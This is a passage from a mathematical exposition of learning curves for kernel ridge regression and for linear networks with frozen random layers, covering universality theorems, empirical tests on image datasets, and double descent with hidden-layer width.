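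Cheng and Montanari still assume x = Σ^{1/2}z, and Σ must have a finite trace. The coordinates of z are either independent with tails no heavier than Gaussian ones, or they may depend on each other as long as convex functions of z that vary slowly stay close to their means. Either assumption implies the Hanson–Wright inequality, which bounds the probability that xᵀMx differs from Tr(ΣM) by more than t:

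2·exp(−c·min(t²/F², t/S)).

Here F² is the sum of the squared entries of Σ^{1/2}MΣ^{1/2}, S is that matrix's largest singular value, and c depends on the tails of z. This bound quantifies the concentration that universality requires.

Cheng and Montanari's bounds are relative to the size of each term. For eigenvalues that fall as a power of their rank, and a ridge λ that is a fixed fraction of κ, the noise term is accurate to a relative error of about n^(−0.99) and the signal term to about n^(−0.49), up to constants and logarithms. The result for the signal term also requires Σₖ (w*ₖ)²/ηₖ to be finite. This means that the source exponent r from the last section must be greater than 1, so the result covers only the smoothest targets. They suspect that the condition is an artefact of their proof.

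They also describe a simpler problem with the same error. For each direction k, we observe √ηₖ·w*ₖ plus independent Gaussian noise of variance ω²/n, and we estimate w* from these observations by ridge regression with ridge κ. The noise level satisfies

ω² = σ² + E,

so the test error itself adds to the noise. The error of this problem is E = bias² + γω². Inserting ω² and solving for E gives the formula for ridge regression, including the factor 1/(1 − γ).

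Polynomial features violate the Hanson–Wright inequality, as the example with D = 100 shows. Misiakiewicz and Saeed (2024), in *A non-asymptotic theory of Kernel Ridge Regression*, therefore split the features after the first m. For the first m, they allow the quadratic form to fluctuate more than Hanson–Wright permits, by a factor A. For the rest, they assume that the kernel matrix of these features alone is close to a multiple of the identity. In the last section's example with strong and weak directions, the weak directions acted as a ridge for exactly this reason. Let

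λₘ = λ + (1/n) Σ_{k>m} ηₖ

be the ridge that the remaining features imply, plus the explicit one. The formula then has a relative error of order

A/√n + √(η_{m+1}/λₘ),

up to logarithms and a factor (nλₘ)^(−6), when the largest eigenvalue is 1. The bound is small if some m satisfies two conditions: the sample must be large enough to average out the fluctuations of the first m features, and the implied ridge must exceed every eigenvalue after the m-th. It covers every target with a finite mean square, so the condition r > 1 disappears. It also covers λ = 0 if the remaining features have enough total variance.

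For inputs spread evenly over a sphere and a kernel that depends only on the inner product, they verify these assumptions. The relative error is then of order

√(D^(ℓ−1)/n) + √(n/D^(ℓ+1)),

where ℓ ≥ 1 is the integer closest to log n/log D. The worst case, halfway between two powers of D, is D^(−1/4). At D = 24 and n = 1,000, the two terms are 0.15 and 0.27 before constants. In their simulations with D = 24, noise variance 0.1 and no ridge, the formula does much better than this. It follows the measured error from n = 2 to n = 20,000 for three kernels, through several peaks.

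The relative bound of Defilippis and colleagues for random features models also depends on concentration assumptions about the features. None of these theorems applies directly to real images, because nobody can check the assumptions for the eigenfunctions of a kernel on such data. Some condition is still necessary, because, as Misiakiewicz and Saeed note, it is easy to construct kernels whose test error does not settle around any fixed value at any sample size.

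### Tests with measured eigenfunctions

To apply the formula to a real data set, we need the eigenvalues and the coefficients vₖ. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, computed them by diagonalising the kernel matrix of the whole data set, training and test images together. They then drew random training sets from the data set, fitted kernel regression and compared the average error with the formula's prediction.

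One experiment used the neural tangent kernel of a two-layer network, which is the inner product of the gradients ∇f(x; θ₀) and ∇f(x′; θ₀) for a very wide network. The two tasks were to separate 0s from 1s and 8s from 9s in the MNIST data set of handwritten digits. In both tasks, the predicted curves matched the averages over 50 training sets. The eigenvalues were almost the same in the two tasks, but the error fell faster for 0s and 1s because that task's coefficients vₖ were concentrated on the leading eigenfunctions.

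They repeated the test with a Gaussian kernel on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The formula again matched the averages, this time over 160 training sets. When they added label noise of variance 0.5, the error rose to a peak and then fell as the sample grew. The measured squared bias fell steadily, so the peak came entirely from the variance, as the theory predicts.

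These experiments are a clean test of universality because the full data set serves as the population. Its eigenfunctions are therefore known exactly, and any mismatch must come from the Gaussian approximation or the finite sample. The calculation uses the labels of the test images, however, so the results are not forecasts. Misiakiewicz and Saeed came closer to a forecast by estimating the eigenvalues and coefficients from 25,000 MNIST images. They predicted the error of interpolating fits with up to 20,000 samples, for a neural tangent kernel of depth 5 and two Gaussian kernels, and again found close agreement. Such estimates become less reliable as the training set approaches the size of the sample used to compute them.

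### Kernels from trained networks

*More Than a Toy* (Wei, Hu and Steinhardt, 2022) takes its kernels from residual networks of 18 to 101 layers, a standard type of image classifier. The features are the gradients at each network's actual weights, both at random initialisation and after training on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Regression on these features comes close to the networks' own performance. With a pretrained 18-layer network, it misclassified 6.7% of the CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 4.3% for further training of the whole network and 14.0% for regression on its last layer alone.

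With millions of features, Σ cannot be obtained, and the eigenvalues of Σ̂ converge too slowly to replace those of Σ well. Wei and colleagues therefore tested generalised cross-validation, which needs only the training data. Across five data sets and many sample sizes and ridges, more than 90% of its predictions were within 0.09 of the measured error, in both absolute and relative terms. On each data set, the predicted and measured errors had a correlation of 0.979 to 0.999. Estimates based on the length of ŵ, which many classical bounds use, had correlations between −0.48 and −0.79, because the length grows with the sample size while the error falls.

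This confirms the relation between training and test error, which does not involve the eigenvectors of Σ. A second experiment tests more of the theory. If ηₖ falls as k^(−α) and (w*ₖ)² grows as k^b, then for noise-free labels and the best ridge, the error should fall as n^(−(α − 1 − b)), the rate n^(−2αr) from the last section. Wei and colleagues computed κ from the kernel matrix, estimated α from how quickly κ falls as n grows, and estimated b in a similar way from the labels.

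| Network and data | Weights | α | b | Predicted exponent | Measured exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 layers, CIFAR-10 | random | 1.535 | 0.468 | 0.066 | 0.059 |
| 18 layers, CIFAR-10 | pretrained | 1.270 | 0.089 | 0.181 | 0.162 |
| 34 layers, CIFAR-100 | random | 1.482 | 0.466 | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| 34 layers, CIFAR-100 | pretrained | 1.257 | 0.128 | 0.128 | 0.124 |

The predictions are slightly too high but rank the four cases correctly. Pretraining makes the eigenvalues fall more slowly, so the features are effectively higher-dimensional, which by itself would make learning harder. Pretraining still helps because it also moves the target towards the leading eigenvectors, and this effect is larger. In all four cases b is positive, so w* has effectively infinite length, and a theorem that requires r > 1 does not apply. The formula works anyway, which supports Cheng and Montanari's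 suspicion that the condition is unnecessary.

### Predicting the error from the covariance of the images

Measured eigenfunctions do not explain why a kernel learns one task before another. Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, replace them with explicit functions. They consider kernels that do not change when both inputs rotate together, which include the Gaussian kernel, the Laplace kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖/s) and the neural tangent kernels of fully connected networks. On the sphere whose radius is the typical length of the data, such a kernel is a power series in the inner product,

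k(x, x′) = Σ_ℓ c_ℓ(xᵀx′)^ℓ/ℓ!.

Let gᵢ be the variance of the data along its i-th principal direction, and zᵢ the coordinate in that direction, rescaled to variance 1. The eigenfunctions in their approximation are products of the Hermite polynomials from the example above (x, (x² − 1)/√2 and so on), evaluated at the zᵢ. An eigenfunction of total degree ℓ has eigenvalue c_ℓ times the product of the gᵢ, each raised to the eigenfunction's degree in zᵢ.

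For a Gaussian kernel of width 2, c_ℓ is proportional to 1/4^ℓ. Suppose three principal directions have variances 1, 0.5 and 0.05. Relative to the constant function's eigenvalue, the eigenvalues are 0.25 for z₁, 0.125 for z₂ and 0.0125 for z₃. The quadratic functions of z₁ and z₂ have eigenvalues 0.0625, 0.031 and 0.016. Kernel regression therefore learns all of these quadratic functions before the linear function z₃.

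Karkada and colleagues prove that the approximation becomes exact for Gaussian data in two limits, one of which is a very wide Gaussian kernel. They also apply it to three sets of real or realistic images: CIFAR-5m (several million synthetic images in the style of CIFAR-10), house numbers from street photographs, and a version of ImageNet with smaller images. The targets include vehicle versus animal and even versus odd number. The formula predicts the learning curves well from only the covariance of the images and the Hermite coefficients of the target, without using a kernel matrix.

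Estimating the coefficients is the most demanding step, and it took 80,000 labelled images. Real images are not exactly Gaussian, so the Hermite polynomials are not quite orthogonal on them. Karkada and colleagues had to orthogonalize the polynomials on the data, one after another, before the predictions for real labels became accurate. The same coefficients can then be used for every kernel.

They also report where the approximation breaks:

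- If the kernel is too narrow, higher-degree eigenvalues no longer fall quickly, and the degrees mix. In a test with a largest variance of 0.83, this happened at widths below about 1.
- The Laplace kernel and the kernels of networks with ReLU activations require inputs of nearly constant length. A useful measure is (Σᵢ gᵢ)²/Σᵢ gᵢ², which should be at least about 20. For raw CIFAR-5m images it is only about 9, so for these kernels they first equalised the variances partially and rescaled every image to the same length.
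- The data can be too far from Gaussian. Agreement was good for CIFAR-10, worse for house numbers and MNIST, and poor for a table of mushroom characteristics.

These failures concern the Gaussian model of the raw inputs. Karkada and colleagues distinguish this model from universality, which has a much weaker requirement, that the quadratic form of the features concentrates. On MNIST, for example, Hermite polynomials are a mediocre description of the eigenfunctions, but the formula is accurate when it uses the measured eigenfunctions.

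### Low-dimensional inputs

Universality itself fails when the quadratic form does not concentrate, and the clearest case is a Laplace kernel on a line. As λ → 0, λxᵀGx tends to the squared distance between the feature vector of x and the span of the training features. For this kernel the distance depends only on the two nearest training points. If they lie at distances a and b on either side of x, the squared distance is

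(2/s) · ab/(a + b),

when a and b are much smaller than the width s. For n random points on the unit interval, a and b are independent and exponentially distributed with mean 1/n. The squared distance has mean 2/(3sn) and a relative standard deviation of 0.89, however large n is. More data brings the neighbours closer, but the fit at x still relies on two of them.

For a noise-free target with random weights of variance 1, this makes the test error a third higher than the formula predicts at every large n. The true error equals the mean squared distance, 2/(3sn), while the formula gives nκ. The eigenvalues are about 2/(sπ²k²), so the condition df₁(κ) = n yields κ = 1/(2sn²) and a predicted error of 1/(2sn).

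The predicted rate is still right here, but it can also be wrong. *Failure and success of the spectral bias prediction for Kernel Ridge Regression* (Tomasini, Sclocchi and Wyart, 2022) studies the target sign(x₁) for data whose density vanishes as |x₁|^χ at the boundary between the classes. In one dimension with χ = 1, a simple estimate shows why the rate fails. The interpolating fit rises from −1 to 1 between the two training points on either side of zero. The gap between these points has probability of order 1/n, so its width is of order n^(−1/2) and the error is of order 1/n. The formula replaces the sample with the population and a ridge κ of order n^(−2). This gives a transition of width κ^(1/3), or n^(−2/3), and a predicted error of order n^(−4/3). The predicted transition is narrower than the gap between the training points, which no interpolating fit can achieve.

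Tomasini and colleagues find that, without a ridge, the formula gives the correct exponent only as the input dimension D tends to infinity. With a ridge, it works when λ is well above a crossover value that scales as n^(−1 − 1/(D + χ)) in the normalisation used here, or n^(−3/2) in the one-dimensional example. Above this value, the ridge spreads the transition over a region containing many training points, whose fluctuations average out. They add that the prediction works very well for images, although images do not satisfy its assumptions either.

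### Mixtures, heavy tails and unequal samples

Some data break the formula in any dimension. Suppose that each sample is x = τz, where z has covariance Σ and τ is an independent random scale with 𝔼[τ²] = 1. The covariance of x is still Σ, but the quadratic form is now close to τ²δ, with δ = Tr(ΣG)/n, so it takes a different value for each sample. For least squares with q = d/n < 1, repeating the leave-one-out argument gives

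E = σ²q/h, where h solves 1 = 𝔼[τ²/(h + qτ²)].

If τ is always 1, then h = 1 − q, which gives the usual error σ²q/(1 − q). If half of the samples have τ² = 0.2 and the other half have τ² = 1.8, the data are a mixture of two Gaussians with the same mean and different covariances. At q = 0.5 the solution is then h = 0.3 and the error is 1.67σ², whereas Gaussian data with the same overall covariance give σ². If τ² is 0 for half of the samples and 2 for the other half, the first half contain no information, so the effective sample size is n/2 and the error diverges at q = 0.5.

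Heavy-tailed data often have such a random scale, because a few inputs are much longer than the rest. Smaller variations in scale raise the error only slightly. When τ² is 0.72 or 1.28, a relative spread of 0.28, h is 0.48 and the error rises to 1.04σ². The error depends on the spread only through its square, which helps to explain why the formula stays accurate for data that are clearly not Gaussian.

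The formulas also hold for a mixture whose components differ only in their means, as long as the distance between the means stays bounded as n grows. The difference in means then changes xᵀGx/n by an amount that tends to zero.

The same reasoning applies when samples come from different sources, such as several instruments with different precision. If sample i has covariance Cᵢ, the equivalent becomes

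𝔼[G] ≈ (λI + (1/n) Σᵢ Cᵢ/(1 + δᵢ))⁻¹, with δᵢ = Tr(Cᵢ𝔼[G])/n.

In general, no single effective ridge κ solves these equations. Bigot, Dabo and Male analyse ridge regression for samples that are not identically distributed.

Unequal covariances do not always change the test error, however. If half of the samples have variance 1.8 in the first half of the coordinates and 0.2 in the second half, and the other samples have the reverse, then 𝔼[G] is a multiple of the identity by symmetry. Every δᵢ is therefore the same, and the equation for Σ = I still holds. For test inputs with covariance I, the error at q = 0.5 is again σ², although each sample's covariance is as uneven as in the mixture with error 1.67σ².

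## What do frozen random layers add to the error?

In ridge regression the number of trained weights equals the input dimension, whereas a network can have any number of trained weights for the same inputs. The simplest model with this freedom is a random features model built from a deep linear network. Let N₁, …, N_L be the widths of its L frozen hidden layers, and let N₀ = d. Layer ℓ is an N_{ℓ−1} × N_ℓ matrix F_ℓ. Its entries are independent with mean zero and variance 1/N_ℓ, so F_ℓF_ℓᵀ averages to the identity. With F = F₁F₂…F_L, the network computes

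f(x) = xᵀFv,

where ridge regression on the hidden activations Fᵀx determines v. The result is a linear function of x with weights ŵ = Fv̂, so the excess test error E keeps its definition.

The hidden layers cannot make the function more complex, but they let the model's size vary while the data stay the same. In the earlier double descent table for Σ = I, changing d also changed the problem. Bach (2023), in *High-dimensional analysis of double descent for linear regression with random projections*, varies only the width and obtains the full double descent curve for a single problem. Nonlinear frozen layers behave much like linear ones with independent noise added. Cui, Zdeborová and Krzakala (2023) conjecture this for deep networks in *Optimal Learning of Deep Random Networks of Extensive-width*.

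### One factor per layer

For fixed hidden layers, the model is ridge regression on inputs Fᵀx with covariance FᵀΣF. Averaging over the training set therefore replaces λ with an effective ridge κ₁ that solves

λ/κ₁ = 1 − Tr[FᵀΣF(FᵀΣF + κ₁I)⁻¹]/n.

The trace still depends on the random layers. Suppose first that there is one hidden layer. The columns of Σ^{1/2}F₁, multiplied by √N₁, are N₁ independent random vectors with covariance Σ. The matrix Σ^{1/2}F₁F₁ᵀΣ^{1/2} is therefore a sample covariance built from N₁ samples, and its nonzero eigenvalues are those of F₁ᵀΣF₁. The central result applies a second time, with N₁ in place of n and κ₁ in place of λ. It turns the trace into df₁(κ₂), where

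κ₁/κ₂ = 1 − df₁(κ₂)/N₁.

With more layers, the same step applies to each in turn, starting from the last. Each one contributes a factor, and the trace stays the same throughout:

λ = κ₂ · (1 − df₁(κ₂)/n) · Π_ℓ (1 − df₁(κ₂)/N_ℓ).

The sample size and the layer widths enter this equation in the same way. The degrees of freedom must be smaller than each of them, so a network cannot resolve more directions than its narrowest layer has units.

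For Σ = I, n = 100, d = 200 and λ = 1, the effective ridge without a hidden layer is 2.41. Adding one hidden layer of width 400 gives κ₁ = 2.24 and κ₂ = 2.61. Atanasov and colleagues derive the equation using free probability. Each layer multiplies the covariance by another noise matrix, which contributes its S-transform to the equation.

### The error for any ridge

Let Σ_F = Σ^{1/2}FFᵀΣ^{1/2}. For fixed layers, the error formula for ridge regression becomes

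E = [κ₁²·w*ᵀΣ^{1/2}(Σ_F + κ₁I)⁻²Σ^{1/2}w* + σ²γ₁]/(1 − γ₁), with γ₁ = Tr[Σ_F²(Σ_F + κ₁I)⁻²]/n.

If a layer is narrower than d, part of the target is not a linear function of the hidden activations. This part acts as extra label noise, so the formula still applies.

Both the signal term and γ₁ contain the resolvent of Σ_F twice, so substituting its equivalent twice would give the wrong answer, as it did for ridge regression. But both are also derivatives with respect to κ₁ of expressions with one resolvent, for which κ₁(Σ_F + κ₁I)⁻¹ ≃ κ₂(Σ + κ₂I)⁻¹. Differentiating brings in the number ψ, the relative change of κ₂ for a given relative change of κ₁:

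1/ψ = 1 + Σ_ℓ (df₁ − df₂)/(N_ℓ − df₁),

with df₁ and df₂ evaluated at κ₂. It equals 1 for infinitely wide layers and is smaller otherwise. The error is then

E = [ψ·bias² + (1 − ψ)·t + σ²γ₁]/(1 − γ₁), with γ₁ = [df₁ − ψ(df₁ − df₂)]/n,

where

bias² = κ₂²·w*ᵀΣ(Σ + κ₂I)⁻²w* and t = κ₂·w*ᵀΣ(Σ + κ₂I)⁻¹w*.

The two expressions differ by one factor of κ₂/(ηₖ + κ₂) for each direction. That factor is below 1, so t is always larger, and much larger when the target lies in directions with variance far above κ₂.

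In the example with λ = 1, |w*| = 1 and σ² = 0.5, the hidden layer of width 400 raises the error from 0.707 to 0.797. The relation between training and test error still holds, with κ₁ in place of κ, so generalised cross-validation on the hidden activations estimates the test error without needing Σ or the layers' statistics.

### Three ridgeless regimes

As λ → 0, one of the factors in the equation for κ₂ must vanish. If d is smaller than both n and the narrowest width N, κ₂ goes to zero and df₁ rises to d. Otherwise, df₁ tends to the smaller of n and N.

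In the **underparameterised** regime, d is smaller than n and all the hidden widths. The last layer can then represent every linear function of x, and the data determine a unique least-squares solution. The hidden layers therefore don't affect the error, which is E = σ²d/(n − d), as in ordinary least squares.

**Bottlenecked: the narrowest width N is the smallest.** The last layer can express only an N-dimensional family of functions. Here κ₁ is zero, df₁(κ₂) = N, and t is the part of the target's variance that lies outside the family. It adds to the label noise, so least squares with N features has the error t + (t + σ²)·N/(n − N), or

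E = t/(1 − N/n) + σ²N/(n − N).

When the weights are Gaussian, the frozen layers affect the error of the least-squares fit only through the width of the narrowest layer. The fit depends on F only through the subspace spanned by its columns, and this random subspace has the same distribution for one layer of width N as for a chain of layers whose narrowest has width N.

**Overparameterised: n is the smallest.** Now df₁(κ₂) = n, and κ₂ is the effective ridge of ridgeless regression without hidden layers. Inserting df₁ = n into the expressions above gives 1 − γ₁ = ψ(1 − γ) and 1/ψ = 1 + (1 − γ)Σ_ℓ r_ℓ, where γ = df₂(κ₂)/n and

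r_ℓ = (n/N_ℓ)/(1 − n/N_ℓ).

The error simplifies to

E = (bias² + σ²γ)/(1 − γ) + (t + σ²)·Σ_{ℓ≥1} r_ℓ.

The first term is the ridgeless error without hidden layers. Each frozen layer adds (t + σ²)·r_ℓ, whatever the widths of the others.

For Σ = I and |w*| = 1, both bias²/(1 − γ) and t equal 1 − n/d, and the formula becomes

E = (1 − n/d)(1 + Σ_{ℓ≥1} r_ℓ) + σ²Σ_{ℓ≥0} r_ℓ,

where the noise sum includes r₀ = (n/d)/(1 − n/d) for the input layer. With n = 100, d = 200, σ² = 0.5 and hidden widths of 400, r₀ is 1 and each hidden layer has r_ℓ = 1/3. The error is 1.0 with no hidden layer, 1.33 with one and 2.0 with three. Predicting zero for every input also gives 1.0, so every frozen layer makes this network worse than no prediction at all.

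The table shows the error as the width of a single hidden layer grows, with n = 100 and no ridge. The middle column uses the example just given. The last column uses the earlier covariance, with ten strong directions of variance 10 and a thousand weak ones of variance 0.1, noise-free labels, and a target of length 1 in the strong directions. Predicting zero in that setting would give an error of 10.

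| Width N | E for Σ = I, d = 200, σ² = 0.5 | E for strong and weak directions, σ² = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.25 | 5.14 |
| 50 | 2.00 | 3.73 |
| 90 | 10.0 | 10.2 |
| 110 | 11.0 | 9.19 |
| 200 | 2.00 | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | 1.11 | 0.20 |
| 10,000 | 1.01 | 0.11 |
| No hidden layer | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The last column shows the complete double descent curve. Below N = 100, the error first falls because wider layers capture more of the target, then rises because the least-squares fit becomes unstable. Beyond the peak, it falls to a much lower level. With Σ = I, the first descent is missing because each added unit captures too little of the target to offset the instability. Once N exceeds n, the error always falls as the layer widens, so the best frozen layer is infinitely wide. Bach points out that such a layer is unnecessary, since ridgeless regression on x gives the same result.

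The peak in the last column occurs without label noise because the part of the target that the layer cannot transmit acts as noise. Zavatone-Veth, Tong and Pehlevan (2022), in *Contrasting random and learned features in deep Bayesian linear regression*, found this for Σ = I and any depth. If some hidden layer is narrower than d, the error diverges where n equals the narrowest width, even for noise-free labels. Additional narrow layers do not create more peaks, and the order of the layers has no effect. They also found that the peak disappears when all layers are trained.

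The evidence for these formulas is good. Bach proved them for one hidden layer in the proportional limit, assuming that the inputs have the form x = Σ^{1/2}z and that the entries of z and F₁ are independent with tails no heavier than Gaussian. In simulations with n = 200, d = 400 and random signs as entries, the average error over 40 repetitions was close to the prediction at every width. For deeper networks, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues used the replica method and confirmed the results in simulations with d = 100.

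### Why frozen depth only adds variance

The weights of the fitted function, averaged over training sets and random layers, are Σ(Σ + κ₂I)⁻¹w*. In the overparameterised regime, κ₂ solves df₁(κ₂) = n, which does not depend on the layer widths. The average function and its squared bias are therefore the same as without hidden layers, so the frozen layers add only variance to the error.

The variance arises because the layers distort the norm that the solution minimises. In the ridgeless limit, the solution is the shortest v that fits the training data. Among the weights ŵ = Fv that fit the data, it therefore minimises ŵᵀ(FFᵀ)⁻¹ŵ when FFᵀ is invertible. If FFᵀ were the identity, this would give the usual interpolating solution. For d = 200 and a width of 400, however, the eigenvalues of FFᵀ range from 0.09 to 2.91, so the penalty on ŵ is over thirty times larger in some directions than in others,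 for reasons unrelated to the target.

Averaging the predictions of m networks that have independent hidden layers and last layers trained on the same data reduces this variance. As m grows, the average approaches ridgeless regression on x, and the extra term (t + σ²)Σ_{ℓ≥1} r_ℓ shrinks in proportion to 1/m. For networks with three hidden layers of width 400, averaging ten of them lowers the error from 2.0 to 1.1.

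More data would remove most of it too. For one hidden layer of width 400, the extra error is 0.333, half of which is amplified label noise. If we averaged the fitted function over many training sets of 100 samples with the hidden layer fixed, only 0.036 of the extra error would remain. The rest comes from the combination of a particular random layer with a particular training set.

In the bottlenecked regime, the narrowest width N affects the bias because κ₂ solves df₁(κ₂) = N, so a smaller N gives a larger κ₂. Adding wider layers changes neither the bias nor the variance.

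These conclusions concern the ridge solution. The formula of Zavatone-Veth and colleagues is more general and describes Bayesian inference, where the network's weights are a random draw from those that fit the training data, weighted by a Gaussian prior. Such a draw has additional variance, which for Σ = I equals

P·(1 − n/d)·Π_ℓ (1 − n/N_ℓ),

where P is the expected squared length of the weights under the prior. This term shrinks as the hidden layers become narrower, because the data then leave a smaller share of the last layer's weights undetermined. A finite width can therefore be best. With P = 4 and the values from the example, a single hidden layer works best at a width of about 340, where the error is 2.83, compared with 3 for an infinitely wide layer.

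### Structured weights

So far the entries of each layer have been independent. Practitioners commonly initialise networks this way, but training makes the entries dependent. *Learning Curves for Deep Structured Gaussian Feature Models* (Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan, 2023) allows the weights within each layer to be correlated, while different layers remain independent.

Correlations between the first-layer weights attached to different inputs have the same effect as transforming the data. Let F₁ = Γ^{1/2}Z, where Z has independent entries and Γ is a fixed covariance. Since xᵀF₁ = (Γ^{1/2}x)ᵀZ, the problem is equivalent to one with first-layer weights Z, inputs Γ^{1/2}x and true weights Γ^{−1/2}w*. If Γ amplifies the input directions that the target depends on, the target becomes easier to learn.

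Suppose Σ = I, d = 2n, the labels are noise-free and w* is a unit vector u. A very wide layer with independent weights gives an error of 0.5. With Γ = I + 10·uuᵀ, the error drops to 0.5/36 = 0.014, the same relative error as for the spiked covariance with s = 10. If Γ instead reduces the variance along u to 0.1, the error rises to 1.65, which is higher than the error of 1 from predicting zero.

Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan prove that without label noise, the average error is lower when the transformed data has an uneven spectrum than when it has a flat one with the same total variance. They average over transformed weights Γ^{−1/2}w* that point in random directions, so w* tends to be large where Γ is large. The result therefore assumes some match between the layer and the target.

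Frozen recurrent weights can add useful structure. An echo-state network feeds a sequence through random recurrent weights and trains only the readout. *Generalization in Representation Models via Random Matrix Theory* (Moakher, Tiomoko and colleagues, 2025) shows that a linear echo-state network is equivalent to ridge regression with an input covariance that gives exponentially less weight to older inputs. In the paper's experiments, this weighting helped when samples were few and the labels depended on recent inputs, but ordinary ridge regression did better with more data or long-range dependencies.

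In later layers, structure can only hurt in the ridgeless limit. Suppose that the units of hidden layer ℓ have weights with covariance C_ℓ. In the overparameterised regime, r_ℓ becomes γ_ℓ/(1 − γ_ℓ), where

γ_ℓ = Tr[C_ℓ²(C_ℓ + κ_ℓI)⁻²]/n and κ_ℓ solves Tr[C_ℓ(C_ℓ + κ_ℓI)⁻¹] = n.

This is the variance factor of an interpolating regression with n samples and N_ℓ inputs of covariance C_ℓ. The N_ℓ fractions in the second trace add up to n, and γ_ℓ is the sum of their squares divided by n. The minimum of γ_ℓ is n/N_ℓ, reached when all the fractions are equal, which happens only when C_ℓ is a multiple of the identity. Any other C_ℓ gives a larger error.

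For example, let half of the 400 hidden units have variance 1.8 and the other half 0.2. With n = 100, γ_ℓ rises from 0.25 to 0.37, as if the layer had 269 units of equal variance, and the error in the example with Σ = I rises from 1.33 to 1.59.

If the eigenvalues of C_ℓ fall as k^(−a) with a > 1, the layer adds about a − 1 + r_ℓ instead of r_ℓ. The a − 1 remains even at infinite width, so for a = 2 the error in the example doubles from 1.0 to 2.0 however wide the layer is. With noise-free labels and data whose covariance also has power-law eigenvalues, the effect on how fast the error falls with sample size depends on the target. If w* points in a random direction, the extra error falls at the same rate as the rest, so the layer does not change the scaling that Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan calculate for this average case. If w* has finite length, t falls more slowly than the squared bias,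 and the layer slows the decline of the error at every width. For a between 1/2 and 1, the layer's contribution vanishes as the width grows, but only as (n/N_ℓ)^((1−a)/a), more slowly than the usual n/N_ℓ.

Structure helps in the first layer and hurts in later ones because only the first layer receives the inputs in a known basis. The first layer's random weights rotate the signal into an arbitrary direction, so a later layer that transmits some directions better than others cannot be matched to the signal. Atanasov and colleagues suggest that an important part of what training contributes is coordination between layers, which independent random weights lack.

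Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan obtained the error formula with the non-rigorous replica method, but they expect that a proof is possible because the ridge regression problem is convex. Atanasov and colleagues rederived it using free probability, and Bach's theorem agrees with it for one hidden layer with independent weights. The claim about later layers also depends on the estimator, because structure in those layers can reduce the error when the weights are a random draw under a prior with large variance.

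### When width limits the error despite excess parameters

Width can still matter in the overparameterised regime, where the network has more trained weights than samples. In the table, for the strong and weak directions, a layer with ten times as many units as samples still gives twice the error of an infinitely wide one. This is because a frozen layer multiplies r_ℓ by t, which can be far larger than the squared bias. Here t is 0.909 and the squared bias is 0.083.

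The gap widens as the sample grows. If w* has finite length, t is approximately κ₂|w*|² for small κ₂, whereas the squared bias of a smooth target falls as κ₂². For a covariance with eigenvalues ηₖ = k^(−α) and a target with source exponent r (unrelated to r_ℓ), Atanasov and colleagues find for noise-free labels and independent weights that

E ~ n^(−2α·min(r, 1)) + n^(−2α·min(r, 1/2))·n/N,

up to constants that depend on the depth. For r ≤ 1/2 the exponents of the two powers agree, and the width begins to matter only when n is a fixed fraction of N. For r > 1/2, which means that w* has finite length, the second term takes over much earlier, at a sample size of order

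n ~ N^(1/(1 + 2α·min(r − 1/2, 1/2))).

For α = 2 and r ≥ 1, the variance from the random layer exceeds the rest of the error once n passes a crossover of order N^(1/3). The error falls as n^(−4) before the crossover and only as 1/(nN) after it. For a target along the first eigenvector and one hidden layer with 1,000 units, the crossover is at about 17 samples. At n = 100 the error is about 230 times that of an infinitely wide layer, although the network has ten times as many trained weights as samples.

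Label noise hides this effect. With α = 2, the noise term of an interpolating fit is about σ² at infinite width, and a hidden layer of 1,000 units raises it by only 11% at n = 100. Unless σ² is tiny, the noise term is much larger than the other terms.

When the width N is smaller than the sample size n, the error scales as N^(−2α·min(r, 1/2)), and more data reduce it only through the factor 1/(1 − N/n). For r > 1/2, the error scales as N^(−α), a slower decay than the n^(−2α·min(r, 1)) of a wide network. For α = 2 and r ≥ 1, doubling the width of a bottlenecked network divides the error by 4, while doubling the sample size for a very wide network divides it by 16.

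Finite width also limits real networks at fairly small sample sizes. Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues (2022), in *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks*, trained all layers of ReLU networks on polynomial targets and compared them with the infinitely wide limit. At each sample size they trained 400 networks, one for each pairing of 20 training sets with 20 initialisations. Networks of width 1,000 matched or beat the infinitely wide limit on small samples but did worse on larger ones. Averaging 20 networks with different initialisations removed much of the gap, which shows that it came from variance due to the random initial weights. The sample size n at which this variance made up half of the error grew only as √N, where N is the width. In these experiments the infinite-width error fell as n^(−2) and the variance of the network's kernel was of order 1/N, so the two become comparable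 at n ~ √N. Networks that learned features more strongly reached this point at larger sample sizes, because training aligned their kernels with the target and reduced the variance between initialisations.

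## Which solution does a fully trained linear network reach?

Frozen random layers raise the error because they distort the norm that the fitted solution minimises, and training those layers can remove the distortion. In three settings with a single output, the trained network computes the ridgeless solution, a ridge solution, or the ridgeless solution plus random weights that the data do not determine. The earlier formulas then give its test error. In this section L counts all weight matrices, so the network f(x) = W_L…W₁x has L − 1 hidden layers.

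### Gradient flow from small initial weights

Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Write wᵀ = W_L…W₁ for the weights of the function that the network computes, and let the column vector a be the transpose of W_L…W₂, the product of all layers above the first. Then w = W₁ᵀa. On the loss ‖y − Xw‖²/n, the first layer changes at the rate

dW₁/dt = (2/n)·a·(y − Xw)ᵀX.

Each row of this matrix is a combination of training inputs, whatever the other layers do. The part of W₁ that acts on directions perpendicular to all the inputs therefore keeps its initial value. Let B be the projection onto those directions. If training brings the loss to zero, the condition Xw = y fixes the rest of w, and the result is

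w = ŵ + B·W₁(0)ᵀa,

where ŵ is the interpolating solution of smallest norm. This holds for any depth and any initial weights.

The second term disappears as the initial weights shrink, provided that a stays bounded. A conservation law ensures this. Menon and Yu (2025), in *An Entropy Formula for the Deep Linear Network*, recall a theorem of Arora, Cohen and Hazan that gradient flow never changes the matrices

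W_{ℓ+1}ᵀW_{ℓ+1} − W_ℓW_ℓᵀ.

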